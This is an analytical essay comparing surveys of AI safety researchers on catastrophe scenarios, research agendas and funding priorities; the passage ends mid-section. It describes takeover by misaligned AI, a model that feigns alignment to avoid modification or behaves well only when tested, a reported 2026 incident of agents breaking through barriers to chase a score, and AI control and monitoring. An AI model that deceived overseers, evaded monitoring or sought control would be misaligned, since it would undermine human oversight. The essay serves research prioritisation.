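- Influence-seeking, the second part of Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and once the systems are capable enough, humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
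- Easy-to-measure goals, the first part of the same essay. AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- War. People fight a war that destroys humanity's prospects, using AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons, and it would not have been so disastrous without developments in AI.
- Misuse. One or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

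Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios", which received the highest median (20%) and mean (25%). The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5% and means between 15% and 18%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, and most of the ones they described had no public write-up.

Adding the separate medians for the first three scenarios, which all involve misaligned AI systems, gives a misleadingly low total of between 30% and 37.5%. When Clarke and colleagues instead added each respondent's three answers and then took the median, the result was 50%. Respondents who gave a high probability to one of the three tended to give a low one to others, so the median for each scenario was low even though the median total was high.

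### How opposed answers average to a flat line

Most respondents had clear favourites among the five scenarios, although the average probabilities were about equal. 64% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

Suppose that three researchers answer as follows.

| Scenario | First researcher | Second researcher | Third researcher | Mean |
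|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 40% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| Influence-seeking | 40% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| Easy-to-measure goals | 5% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| War | 5% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Misuse | 5% | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Other | 5% | 5% | 40% | 17% |

Each researcher puts a combined 80% on two scenarios, and no two researchers share a favourite, but the mean is 17% in every row. Three people with no opinion who answered 17% to everything would produce the same means. A funder who saw only the means might divide the money equally among six kinds of work, and all three researchers would consider most of it wasted.

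The mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the individual answers and their mean, distinguishes the two groups. It is zero for the three people with no opinion and about 16 points for the three in the table. In the survey it was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. For comparison, Clarke and colleagues note that it would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. For "Superintelligence" the deviation was 13 points, a little under half of that, and the middle half of respondents gave the scenario between 5% and 20%.

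Respondents held these distinct opinions without much confidence. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The disagreement may therefore reflect different guesses more than settled theories. Clarke and colleagues concluded that people should explore the scenarios in more detail, particularly as "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the others but was not rated more likely. They acknowledged that people might still disagree because the question is hard to make progress on, but thought too few had tried for anyone to know.

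Most respondents (69%) said they now gave "Superintelligence" a lower probability than in their first year in the field. They may have done so without finding its premises less plausible, because the conditional probabilities must add up to a fixed total, and a person who learns of a new way for things to go wrong has to lower the probability of the old ones. Almost all the other scenarios had come to people's attention only in the four years or so before the write-up.

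### The objections to the question

The organisers defined a catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One commenter noticed that this covers some strange cases. For example, a nuclear war in 2050 that destroyed humanity's prospects would count as a catastrophe due to AI if nobody had built AGI by then and an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Daniel Filan, who had answered the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

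Schuett agreed with the criticism. His best guess was that most participants hadn't thought of these cases, so the cases probably hadn't distorted the results much, but he admitted that this was hard to tell and that Filan's comment was evidence against it. He mentioned other weaknesses, particularly that the scenarios were not clearly mutually exclusive, and advised readers to treat the results as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible.

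Another commenter objected that the definition combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little, although an expert who fears the first might want to stop AI research and one who fears the second might want to fund more of it. An organiser answered that it was reasonable to combine them because both kinds of catastrophe result from human decisions about AI, but that the instructions should have made this clear. He added that the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought had gone wrong, not what they would do about it. The answer is fair given that purpose, but it means the results are less useful for setting priorities, which was one of the organisers' aims.

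The overlap between scenarios may have been the bigger problem. The instructions separated "Superintelligence" from influence-seeking by the number of AI systems, and misuse from war by whether the misuse took place in a war that AI had made possible. Real disasters may fit more than one scenario. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents pursued a measurable score, which resembles the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, but there were hundreds of them and they broke through barriers to get it, which is closer to influence-seeking.

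The survey is more than six years old, and its organisers did not publish a second round. The possibility that a small group uses AI to seize power for itself did not fit well into the five scenarios, but it has since become prominent enough that the Summit's organisers asked attendees about it directly.

### Seventeen accounts of how it might happen

McLean asked interviewees whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. They could describe any scenario, and he asked them to reason from their own view of the world rather than defer to others.

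The most common story was takeover by a misaligned AI. Somebody builds a very capable autonomous system whose goals differ slightly from its operator's. It may pretend to be aligned so that nobody modifies it, and it seizes control because that would help it reach its goals. Seven interviewees accepted this story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, answered the objection that a program can't do much from inside a computer. He argued that even a system no cleverer than he is could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself cheaply, because a thousand copies working constantly would outnumber most university departments. He thought the team behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably had no more than a hundred people. The 700 agents that attacked a company in July 2026 make his argument easier to believe, though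 they came nowhere near taking control of anything.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind was one of the two who rejected the standard story. He said it assumed that AI systems would behave like literal-minded genies that misunderstand every wish, whereas language models had turned out to be good at guessing what people mean. Someone can ask for a short program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but expected it to happen because a person had asked for it. The 2026 attack does not settle the question, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue a high score. Turner's argument is stronger against stories in which AI misreads its instructions than against those in which training makes it care about something else.

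Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. If one happened, she expected it to come from a military AI, which would already have weapons. She worried more that AI would concentrate wealth and power so heavily that the inequality became permanent, and put the chance of that at around 5%. At present most people can earn something by working, which limits how poor they can become. She feared that this limit would disappear if machines did everything better. That fear was one reason she favoured releasing AI models openly.

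Others described slower kinds of failure. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, feared that if AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules spread through banking, law and other institutions, people might lose trust in those institutions and withdraw from them, as customers withdraw money in a bank run. She thought that trust would be very hard to rebuild. Filan imagined AI systems coming to run an economy that hardly needs people. At some point it would stop making sense for humans to be in charge, and they would live on in something like a wildlife reserve.

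Interviewees also named different causes. Four emphasised recklessness by the companies building the most advanced systems, while one was more worried about people misusing openly released models. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge saw humanity's failure to coordinate as the root of the problem and compared it to the decades of slow progress on climate change. Four others were reluctant to name any single story and expected a complicated chain of events. McLean often had to press people for concrete answers, so some of the stories were illustrations rather than forecasts.

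### What "seven respondents" means

McLean asks readers of *Big Picture AI Safety* not to assume that respondents left out of a count disagree. The interviews didn't all cover the same topics, so "seven respondents accept the takeover story" means that at least seven accept it and thought it important enough to mention.

Of the 17 interviewees, seven accepted the takeover story and two rejected it, but the count does not show what the other eight thought. McLean's report is therefore compatible with an acceptance rate anywhere from 41% (7 of 17) to 88% (15 of 17). Comparing the seven with the two is safer, but it may still mislead, because people who object to a standard story may be more likely to speak up than people who find it obvious.

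The wording of the question adds to the difficulty. An interviewee asked for the *most likely* path may name inequality and still consider takeover a real possibility, as Belrose did. On a form like Clarke's, her two estimates would give a ratio of takeover to lasting inequality of about one to five. A count of stories would list her under inequality and omit her estimate for takeover.

McLean came away less worried about the classic takeover story and more worried about complicated or structural dangers such as inequality and the collapse of institutions. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, although he could not interview anybody from MIRI, whose staff would probably have defended them. He warns that participants may have changed their minds between the interviews and publication. Two of them, Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda, have since put the chance that AI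 kills everyone, or something close to it, at 10% or more. Those estimates don't show whether either of them has changed his view of how it would happen.

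## Which research agendas do they find most promising?

In early 2024 AE Studio asked its respondents how promising they found the families of research in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 catalogue that sorts technical work into four groups. Respondents ranked them in this order, which most of them also guessed their colleagues would choose:

| Place | Group in the catalogue | Examples |
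|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand existing models | Evaluations, interpretability |
| 2 | Control the thing | Preventing deception, fine-tuning or editing models, making goals robust |
| 3 | Make AI solve it | Scalable oversight, "cyborgism" (people using models to extend their own thinking) |
| 4 | Theory | Provably safe designs, corrigibility, theories of agency and cooperation |

### How the scoring and the groups shape the ranking

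AE Studio scored each answer from −2 ("very unpromising") to +2 ("very promising") and added up the scores for each research direction. With 125 respondents, a direction's total can range from −250 to +250. This method favours directions that many people mildly like over directions that divide them, as the imaginary ratings below show.

| Answer | Points | Direction X | Direction Y |
|---|---|---|---|
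| Very promising | +2 | 20 people | 70 people |
| Somewhat promising | +1 | 80 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Somewhat unpromising | −1 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **120 points** | **110 points** |

Direction X has a higher total score than direction Y, although more than three times as many people find Y very promising. A funder who wants steady returns might choose X, while one hoping for a breakthrough might choose Y. Theory's total could be low for the same reason if it has a few devoted supporters and many sceptics. AE Studio released the individual answers, so anyone can check whether it does.

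AE Studio's survey also had respondents rate some agendas as a group. Its question on "controlling the AI" covered deception, model edits, value alignment and goal robustness, so a respondent who admired the work on deception but thought model editing was useless had to give both the same rating. AE Studio's summary also puts evaluations and interpretability together in first place, so it doesn't show which one respondents preferred.

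The third group is the hardest to interpret because it combines scalable oversight with proposals to hand alignment research over to AI. The 2023 catalogue says the big laboratories "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". Respondents may have doubted scalable oversight, or they may have liked it and rated the group lower because they didn't trust AI to do the research.

Some work fits in more than one group. The catalogue lists activation engineering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, both as a way to test theories about the model and as a way to control it. It puts red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) in the group for understanding existing models, but a member of the MATS training programme who commented on AE Studio's results grouped it with control and oversight methods.

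The catalogue leaves out governance, so AE Studio's respondents could not rate it. When Euan McLean let his 17 interviewees name any research direction, four chose governance, as many as chose evaluations.

### Quick results or good research?

Berg and colleagues suspect that respondents favour evaluations and interpretability because researchers can make "direct, tangible, measurable, and prestigious" progress there in the short term. They call these approaches "something of a local optimum", meaning that they look better than similar approaches but may be worse than very different ones.

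Respondents may simply have rated this work highly because they think it will help. Researchers also rely on measurable results to discover that a method has failed, so preferring such results need not be short-sighted. AE Studio did not ask respondents why they found a direction promising, so we can't tell from its ratings which explanation is right.

AE Studio has a stake in the first explanation because it pursues neglected approaches itself. It disclosed this, and said most such approaches would probably fall into the unpopular theory group. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the catalogue's third edition, puts AE Studio's programme under goal robustness, which belonged to the second-ranked group in the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition describes the programme as finding overlooked *empirical* ideas and prototyping them. If so, AE Studio's work is closer to what respondents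 liked than the company thought.

One result in AE Studio's appendix counts slightly against its explanation. Respondents who more strongly preferred a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later tended to rate theory higher, with a correlation of 0.19. If a taste for quick rewards explained the ranking, they should have rated it lower.

AE Studio suggests that people who care less about the distant future feel less urgency about alignment and so have more patience for theory. But the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and the company made many such comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. How people feel about money may also have little to do with the pressure on a researcher whose grant ends in a year. The MATS commenter gave some support to the idea of such pressure, saying that funders seem to set a high bar for speculative work on new paradigms.

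### Applicants and mentors at MATS

The same commenter reported that MATS's applicants for summer 2024 and the mentors interested in teaching them ranked research in about the same order as AE Studio's respondents. They put understanding existing models first, methods of control and oversight in the middle, and theory last. This supports AE Studio's result, but the groups are not independent, because many MATS applicants read the sites where AE Studio recruited, and applicants have a reason to like the subjects that mentors teach.

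Interpretability was the most common research topic in the programme itself. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS found that 52% of its scholars' presentations featured it. By a stricter count, 44% of their research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17% on oversight and control. For the following summer, MATS planned to cut interpretability to 35% and raise oversight and control to 27%, citing its own priorities and the available mentors. It planned this even though interpretability still attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors.

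The gender makeup of these groups may also affect the ranking. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programmes who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability leaned most towards men and interest in AI governance leaned most towards women. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, which the 2023 catalogue files under theory. In AE Studio's mostly male sample, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of control rather than coexistence. That difference is uncertain because the sample included perhaps a dozen women, but a more balanced sample might have rated cooperative work higher.

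### What respondents called neglected

AE Studio also asked respondents to write in what they thought the field neglected, and why. Several called for people from other disciplines, including cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy. One wrote that "AI alignment is dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature". Respondents offered few practical suggestions for bringing these people in.

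Respondents also complained that researchers don't coordinate, don't agree on strategy and have no objective way to measure whether research has made a difference. If they are right about measurement, their own ratings of promise are based mostly on judgement and fashion. Some thought that unclear standards for who counts as an alignment researcher could reward good communication more than good research.

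AE Studio doesn't say how many people made each point. It published four takeaways that it called "opinionated", so the themes it picked may not be the most common ones.

Some respondents named brain-like AGI safety as an especially neglected approach. Researchers in this area study the brain circuits behind human social and moral instincts, hoping to build something similar into an AI. The 2023 catalogue estimated that one person worked full time on its version of this agenda, and named Steve Byrnes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* initially left out his work, and the editors added it after he commented that the previous edition had included it. The 2025 edition lists six outputs on the subject. A survey based on the first version of the 2024 catalogue would have missed this agenda.

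The editors acknowledge these limits. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and they use only public information. Someone from AE Studio pointed out that the 2025 edition listed the company's three outputs under titles that didn't exist, although the links were correct, and suspected that a language model had invented the titles.

### McLean's interviewees

McLean finished his interviews just before AE Studio's survey, so the two show opinion at about the same time. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that the most popular answers to his open question about research were mechanistic interpretability, chosen by six people, and black-box evaluations (tests of a model's outward behaviour) and governance research, chosen by four each. Two people spoke against interpretability.

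Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category. Neural networks may contain no structure that people can understand. If they do contain such structure, interpretability might show whether a system is being honest, which would help with almost everything else, from checking models before release to investigating accidents.

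Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought interpretability essential. He saw the main danger as a deceptive model, one that behaves well only because it is hiding what it wants. He described training as a search through possible models, in which developers can change many settings. A change might greatly affect the chance of ending up with a deceptive model, but developers don't know whether it raises or lowers that chance. He thought only looking inside the model could tell them fairly reliably.

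Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that the field should put more of its effort into evaluations, which she estimated could get "up to 85% of what we need". She thought interpretability might provide all of it with breakthroughs, but she saw no traction, no good definition of it and probably not enough time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also wanted the balance to shift towards evaluations.

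Hubinger and Cotra seem to disagree about what makes up the 15% that evaluations miss. Evaluations that catch 85% are well worth funding if the rest are ordinary faults. But if the rest are deceptive models, which behave well because someone is testing them, the evaluations miss the cases Hubinger fears most. Researchers can therefore disagree about how much money each method deserves because they disagree about how likely deception is.

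Some of the governance answers called for technical work. Ben Cottier wanted research on how an international watchdog could detect that somebody is training a large model. David Krueger wanted researchers to show policymakers how little anyone understands about these systems, since people who don't know the field fill the gaps with "wildly optimistic assumptions". Outside the three main groups, two interviewees wanted ways to control dangerous systems without changing their goals. Adam Gleave favoured making AI systems harder to trick, partly because many oversight schemes have one AI system supervise another. He warned that if each system can fool the next, they may end up hacking one another in ways that are hard to detect.

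The answers depended on the question. When McLean asked how the AI safety community might have prevented a catastrophe, eight people mentioned technical solutions, and four of them emphasised scalable oversight. But scalable oversight was not one of the three most popular answers when he asked for the best research direction. People may think a method is necessary but not name it as the best direction because another seems more important, or because large companies already work on it.

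McLean often asked whether the favoured research could backfire by making AI more capable. Interviewees commonly objected to this way of thinking, because any useful safety research might make AI more capable. Cotra thought research was worth doing if it greatly improved people's ability to understand and control AI systems, even if it also sped up AI development somewhat.

### How views of interpretability have changed

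Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in full how a network computes its answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this shift, which took place over the year before publication. The team now looks for problems that must be solved to get from today's models to a safe AGI, picks those that suit its skills, and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems that stand in for the real one. It wants more researchers who share its goals to do the same.

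Google DeepMind therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, or using simple tools to detect and adjust its internal signals, and trying more complex ones only when these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers were studying whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering of the model's internal signals worked better than more complex methods.

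In September 2025, a few months before the team published this advice, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by writing that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead" and that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's own description is a little milder. He calls himself fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, but excited about studying the general behaviour of models and using interpretability tools on practical problems.

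This brings Nanda closer to Cotra's 2024 position, since he now also prefers methods that give results soon, but it doesn't refute Hubinger's argument. If Hubinger is right that only a deep understanding of a model's internals can rule out deception, and Nanda is right that this understanding is out of reach, then no available method can rule out deception. A researcher who accepts both claims should think alignment is harder than it looked in 2024.

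Nanda's pivot is one influential team's decision, and other researchers continue the older work. The 2025 catalogue, which covers the year to the end of November, lists 44 outputs on sparse coding (breaking a network's activity down into features that people can name) and 33 on reverse-engineering, but only three under pragmatic interpretability. The last figure understates the change, because the label was new and the catalogue puts some work that fits Google DeepMind's description, on steering and monitoring models, in other categories. No survey has asked interpretability researchers which approach they now favour.

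The word "interpretability" has become broader since AE Studio's 2024 survey. Nanda's stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* programme includes simple methods such as reading a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and carefully intervening on it. Many of the survey's respondents would have called some of that evaluation. If someone repeated the survey and interpretability again came near the top, the result could reflect support for work that hardly any respondents had in mind the first time.

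The categories have also changed. The 2025 catalogue now has separate sections for interpretability and evaluations, which shared first place in AE Studio's summary. MATS defines its largest track by method instead of agenda. The track includes anyone who runs machine learning experiments on real models, whether they work on interpretability, evaluations, control or oversight, and it spans three of the four groups that AE Studio's respondents ranked.

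### Is automated alignment research a plan?

Respondents to AE Studio's survey were fairly unenthusiastic about having AI solve alignment. By February 2026, attendees at the Summit on Existential Security were arguing over whether the strategy could work, and sceptics asked whether it contained anything "differential".

"Differential" here means that the strategy has to help alignment more than it helps AI development in general. For example, if alignment needs another 30 years of work at the present pace and AGI is ten years away, a third of the alignment work will be complete when AGI arrives. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, the fraction is still a third, because alignment needs six years and AGI arrives in two. If AI makes alignment research fifteen times faster and AI development only five times faster, both finish in two years.

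A developer could create that difference by putting most of its AI researchers on safety at the critical moment. That would be a plan, but the developer would have to slow down while its competitors did not. A general prediction that AI will become good at research doesn't make any developer do this.

The strategy also works only if people can judge the research. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers gives it some support, but only for alignment failures that people can already measure. Alignment researchers worry most about problems that nobody can measure well. Supporters could answer that many hard problems contain smaller, measurable ones, and sceptics could reply that choosing the right ones is the hard part.

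The 2023 catalogue identified two other assumptions behind scalable oversight, that capabilities will not jump suddenly and that models will not irreversibly acquire wrong goals. Both would probably need to hold for people to check the work of more capable systems. The catalogue was written before companies had much experience using AI agents for research, but the experience since then has mostly involved systems that people can still check.

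AI control is one possible answer. It tries to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are misaligned, by monitoring them and limiting the damage they can do. Greenblatt recommended this kind of work in McLean's interviews. The 2023 catalogue estimated that about ten people worked on Redwood's version of it, and the 2025 edition lists 22 outputs on control. Control would make it safer to have an AI system do research before anyone has shown that its goals are good, but the people using it would still have to recognise bad research.

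One critic of control, a reader of the 2025 catalogue, thought it was making disaster *more* likely by reducing the number of "canaries", early failures that would warn people of the danger. The objection depends on whether people would act on the warnings. If a small failure would lead companies to stop and fix their systems, preventing it removes a useful warning. If they would patch the fault and carry on, preventing it does little harm, and the research that the AI system completes in the meantime may be valuable.

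## Where do they want the next money and people to go?

AE Studio's respondents rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising work, but that doesn't mean a funder should put the next grant there. People who call a research direction promising are judging it as a whole, while a funder needs to know its marginal value, which is what another $10 million or ten more researchers would add, given the money and people it already has.

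Suppose a large research programme has spent $100 million and lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came early, so another $10 million would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. A small programme has spent $2 million and lowered the risk by half a point, but another $10 million would lower it by a full point. The small programme should get the next grant, even though the large one has reduced the risk twenty times as much so far.

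*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how much people with experience in alignment, especially in awarding grants, valued various goods. The blogger who ran the survey kept 50 of 61 responses, dropping the rest mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question. Respondents manage very different sums, so instead of dollars the blogger used a common unit: a training programme like MATS producing one more technical alignment researcher, "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the next one it could add. A reader worked out from the median answers that a new AI journalist was worth about 1.2 technical researchers, and wondered whether journalists were still rare enough for each extra one to matter a lot. A commenter pointed out that a high value for MATS graduates does not straightforwardly imply that MATS should get more money.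 The next graduate it could produce may be weaker, or cost more to find, than its typical one.

O'Brien and colleagues, in the IAPS survey, and the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked about extra resources more directly.

### How the IAPS survey scored research areas

O'Brien and colleagues asked about 105 areas of technical work and left out governance. They grouped the areas into 20 categories, ranging from provable safety to hardware security. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas in each, skipping any they didn't know. On average, they rated about ten areas.

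Respondents rated an area's importance and tractability by how strongly they agreed with a statement about each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, the statement was that solving the area's problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, it was that about $10 million extra over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. An area's promise score is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the maximum is 25.

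The importance statement is about solving the whole problem, but the tractability statement is only about making progress on it. An area could therefore score 25 even if the next $10 million would bring measurable progress equal to 1% of what a solution needs.

The scale also measures how strongly people agree, not how much good they expect. One respondent may be certain that a research area would cut the risk by 10%, call that significant, and answer 5. Another may see a 50% chance that an area would cut the risk by 90%, and answer 3 because they are unsure. The second respondent gives the lower rating despite expecting an average reduction of 45%, more than four times as much as the first.

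The score also does not subtract possible harm. One respondent worried that the top-ranked area, research into how new abilities emerge in larger models, might help developers build more dangerous systems and cancel out the benefit to safety.

| Area | Mean importance (raters) | Mean tractability (raters) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
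| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of cyber skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, by the organisers' count. All six areas in the category on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 18. Work on the mathematics of deep learning ranked near the bottom, and the study of how training algorithms search for good solutions came last of the 76 ranked areas, with a score of 4.67. This roughly matches AE Studio's ranking.

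### How firm is the order?

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its mean importance would have been 4.67 and its score 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, which would have put it third. A 3 would have put it sixth. Sixteen people rated the area now in sixth place, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, so lowering one importance rating by a point would have reduced its score only from 18.59 to 18.33.

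Averages of a few ratings vary more than averages of many, so areas with few raters tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. The IAPS ranking fits this pattern. Of the eight areas with only three ratings for importance, three are in the top twelve and five are in the bottom nine.

The top rankings also depend on fewer people than you might think from the table. Four of the top five areas come from two categories, one on how models reason and scale and the other on evaluations for particular dangers. No ranked area in either category has more than four ratings on either question. People rated whole categories, so perhaps eight respondents produced four of the top five places. Three of the evaluation areas came second, third and fifth, and the remaining one, tests of whether AI can do AI research, received too few ratings to be ranked.

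The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking is more reliable. If all three people who rated the last-placed area had given it one more point on both questions, it would have scored 10.00 and risen only to 64th. A funder can reasonably conclude that these respondents preferred evaluations of dangerous capabilities to deep learning theory, but not that they preferred the first area to the fourth.

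O'Brien and colleagues also mistakenly say that every area on their list of the 15 most promising averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability. Research on the safety of groups of interacting agents averaged 3.86 for tractability, and research on how language models reason averaged 3.50. Exactly 15 areas do meet the threshold, but the list omits two of them, research on communication between agents and research on building AI that accommodates several value systems at once.

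Another problem is that almost nobody compared areas across the whole field. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate the areas they knew, partly so that any bias towards their own work would be about the same everywhere. An equal bias would raise every score and leave the order unchanged, but some specialists may rate more generously than others. People who chose the category on deep learning theory gave two of its four areas a mean importance of 2.00 ("disagree"), while those who rated evaluations for particular dangers gave three areas a mean of at least 4.50. Both groups may have judged correctly, or theorists may be modest and evaluators enthusiastic. We can't tell which from the survey, because the groups weren't asked to rate each other's areas. If the organisers had also asked everyone to rate the same five areas, they could have measured and corrected for differences in generosity.

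The two-year limit can also hide the difference between slow work and hopeless work. If a theoretical programme needs six years of groundwork before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, an honest respondent would have to disagree that $10 million would bring measurable advances in two years. The respondent would give the same answer for a programme that could never work. An evaluation team, by contrast, can build a new test in a few months and point to the result.

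The low threshold for severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) may also affect the ranking, because the importance statement gives no extra weight to preventing extinction. Respondents who care most about extinction could still rate an area highly for its effect on much smaller accidents. AE Studio's respondents and McLean's interviewees answered with alignment or existential risk in mind, so the rankings would have differed even if the groups' opinions were identical.

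O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is a low bar, because respondents rated about ten areas in their own field, and few specialists are likely to think that nothing in their field is worth funding.

### Important, but not for $10 million

The organisers also listed areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Their summary mentions eight, and the table below shows the eight with a gap of at least one point between the two means.

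| Area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Securing the supply chain of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
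| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

Six of the eight are security engineering, such as confidential computing, which uses sealed-off parts of a computer chip to protect a model while it runs. The other two are about understanding models deeply.

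Only two of the eight areas scored below 3, the neutral point on this scale, so "not tractable" is too strong a description. A respondent who thinks that $10 million would all be spent on planning, but that $200 million would secure the supply chain, would disagree with the tractability statement and still want the larger project. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years, and suggest that governments pay for much of the work. But the survey had no question about larger sums, so it doesn't show whether respondents expected more money to help.

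In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among security specialists. They interviewed more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society and held a workshop to refine the results. They listed the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective priorities were also among the ten most important: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents.

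Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a summary by the security company that employs three of the paper's authors, explains the difference by scale. The most cost-effective priorities are common tools that the field lacks, while the most important ones tend to need action by governments or large institutions, or deep technical research. Irregular has an interest in the outcome, since it sells security testing to AI companies and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute that co-wrote it, had independent reviewers check whether the interest had affected the recommendations. The two studies also share some contributors, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the 2026 paper and whom O'Brien and colleagues thank for his advice. Still, the agreement on confidential computing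 makes it less likely that its place in the IAPS list only reflects the views of seven unusual raters.

### Where specialists agreed and disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the variance of the importance ratings and the variance of the tractability ratings. Variance is zero when everyone gives the same rating and grows with the square of the ratings' distance from the mean.

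| Area | Combined variance | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Most agreement** | | |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | 6 |
| Security of systems with many agents | 0.34 | 8 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | 13 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | 14 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | 4 |
| **Most disagreement** | | |
| Verifiable and robust AI designs | 2.80 | 45 |
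| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 | 60 |
| Datacentre security | 2.21 | 34 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 | 62 |
| Tamper-proofing of hardware | 1.95 | 48 |

The five areas with the most agreement all rank in the top 14, partly because an area can average close to 5 only if hardly anyone gives it a low rating. But these areas also have more raters than most of the areas above them, so a cautious funder may prefer them to the top three.

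Respondents disagree more than the averages suggest. Twelve people rated the importance of verifiable AI designs, systems built so that somebody can prove they are safe, and their average was 3.92, just below "agree". Only two sets of twelve answers fit that average and the published variance of 2.63. In one, eight people agreed and four disagreed. In the other, nine agreed and three disagreed. In both, nobody chose "neutral" and most people gave the maximum rating, so a funder could hear that this area is among the best or the worst uses of money, depending on whom they asked.

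The core of mechanistic interpretability is feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts a network uses and trace how they combine. The seven people who rated its importance were also split, either five to two or four to three in favour. But specialists who chose the same category agreed that researchers should test whether interpretability methods are reliable and apply them. So when Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction, it moved from work these specialists disagreed about to work they agreed on.

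For smaller grants, O'Brien and colleagues recommend dangerous-capability evaluations, scalable oversight tools and work on systems with many agents, and say that all three have strong expert consensus. Their survey's ratings support the evaluations and the multi-agent work. But the best-rated area in their scalable oversight category was debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and it ranked only 32nd. They may have been thinking of tools for monitoring agents, which ranked fourth but which they put in another category.

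### What the Summit's attendees wanted more of

The Summit's organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin" to various risks. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

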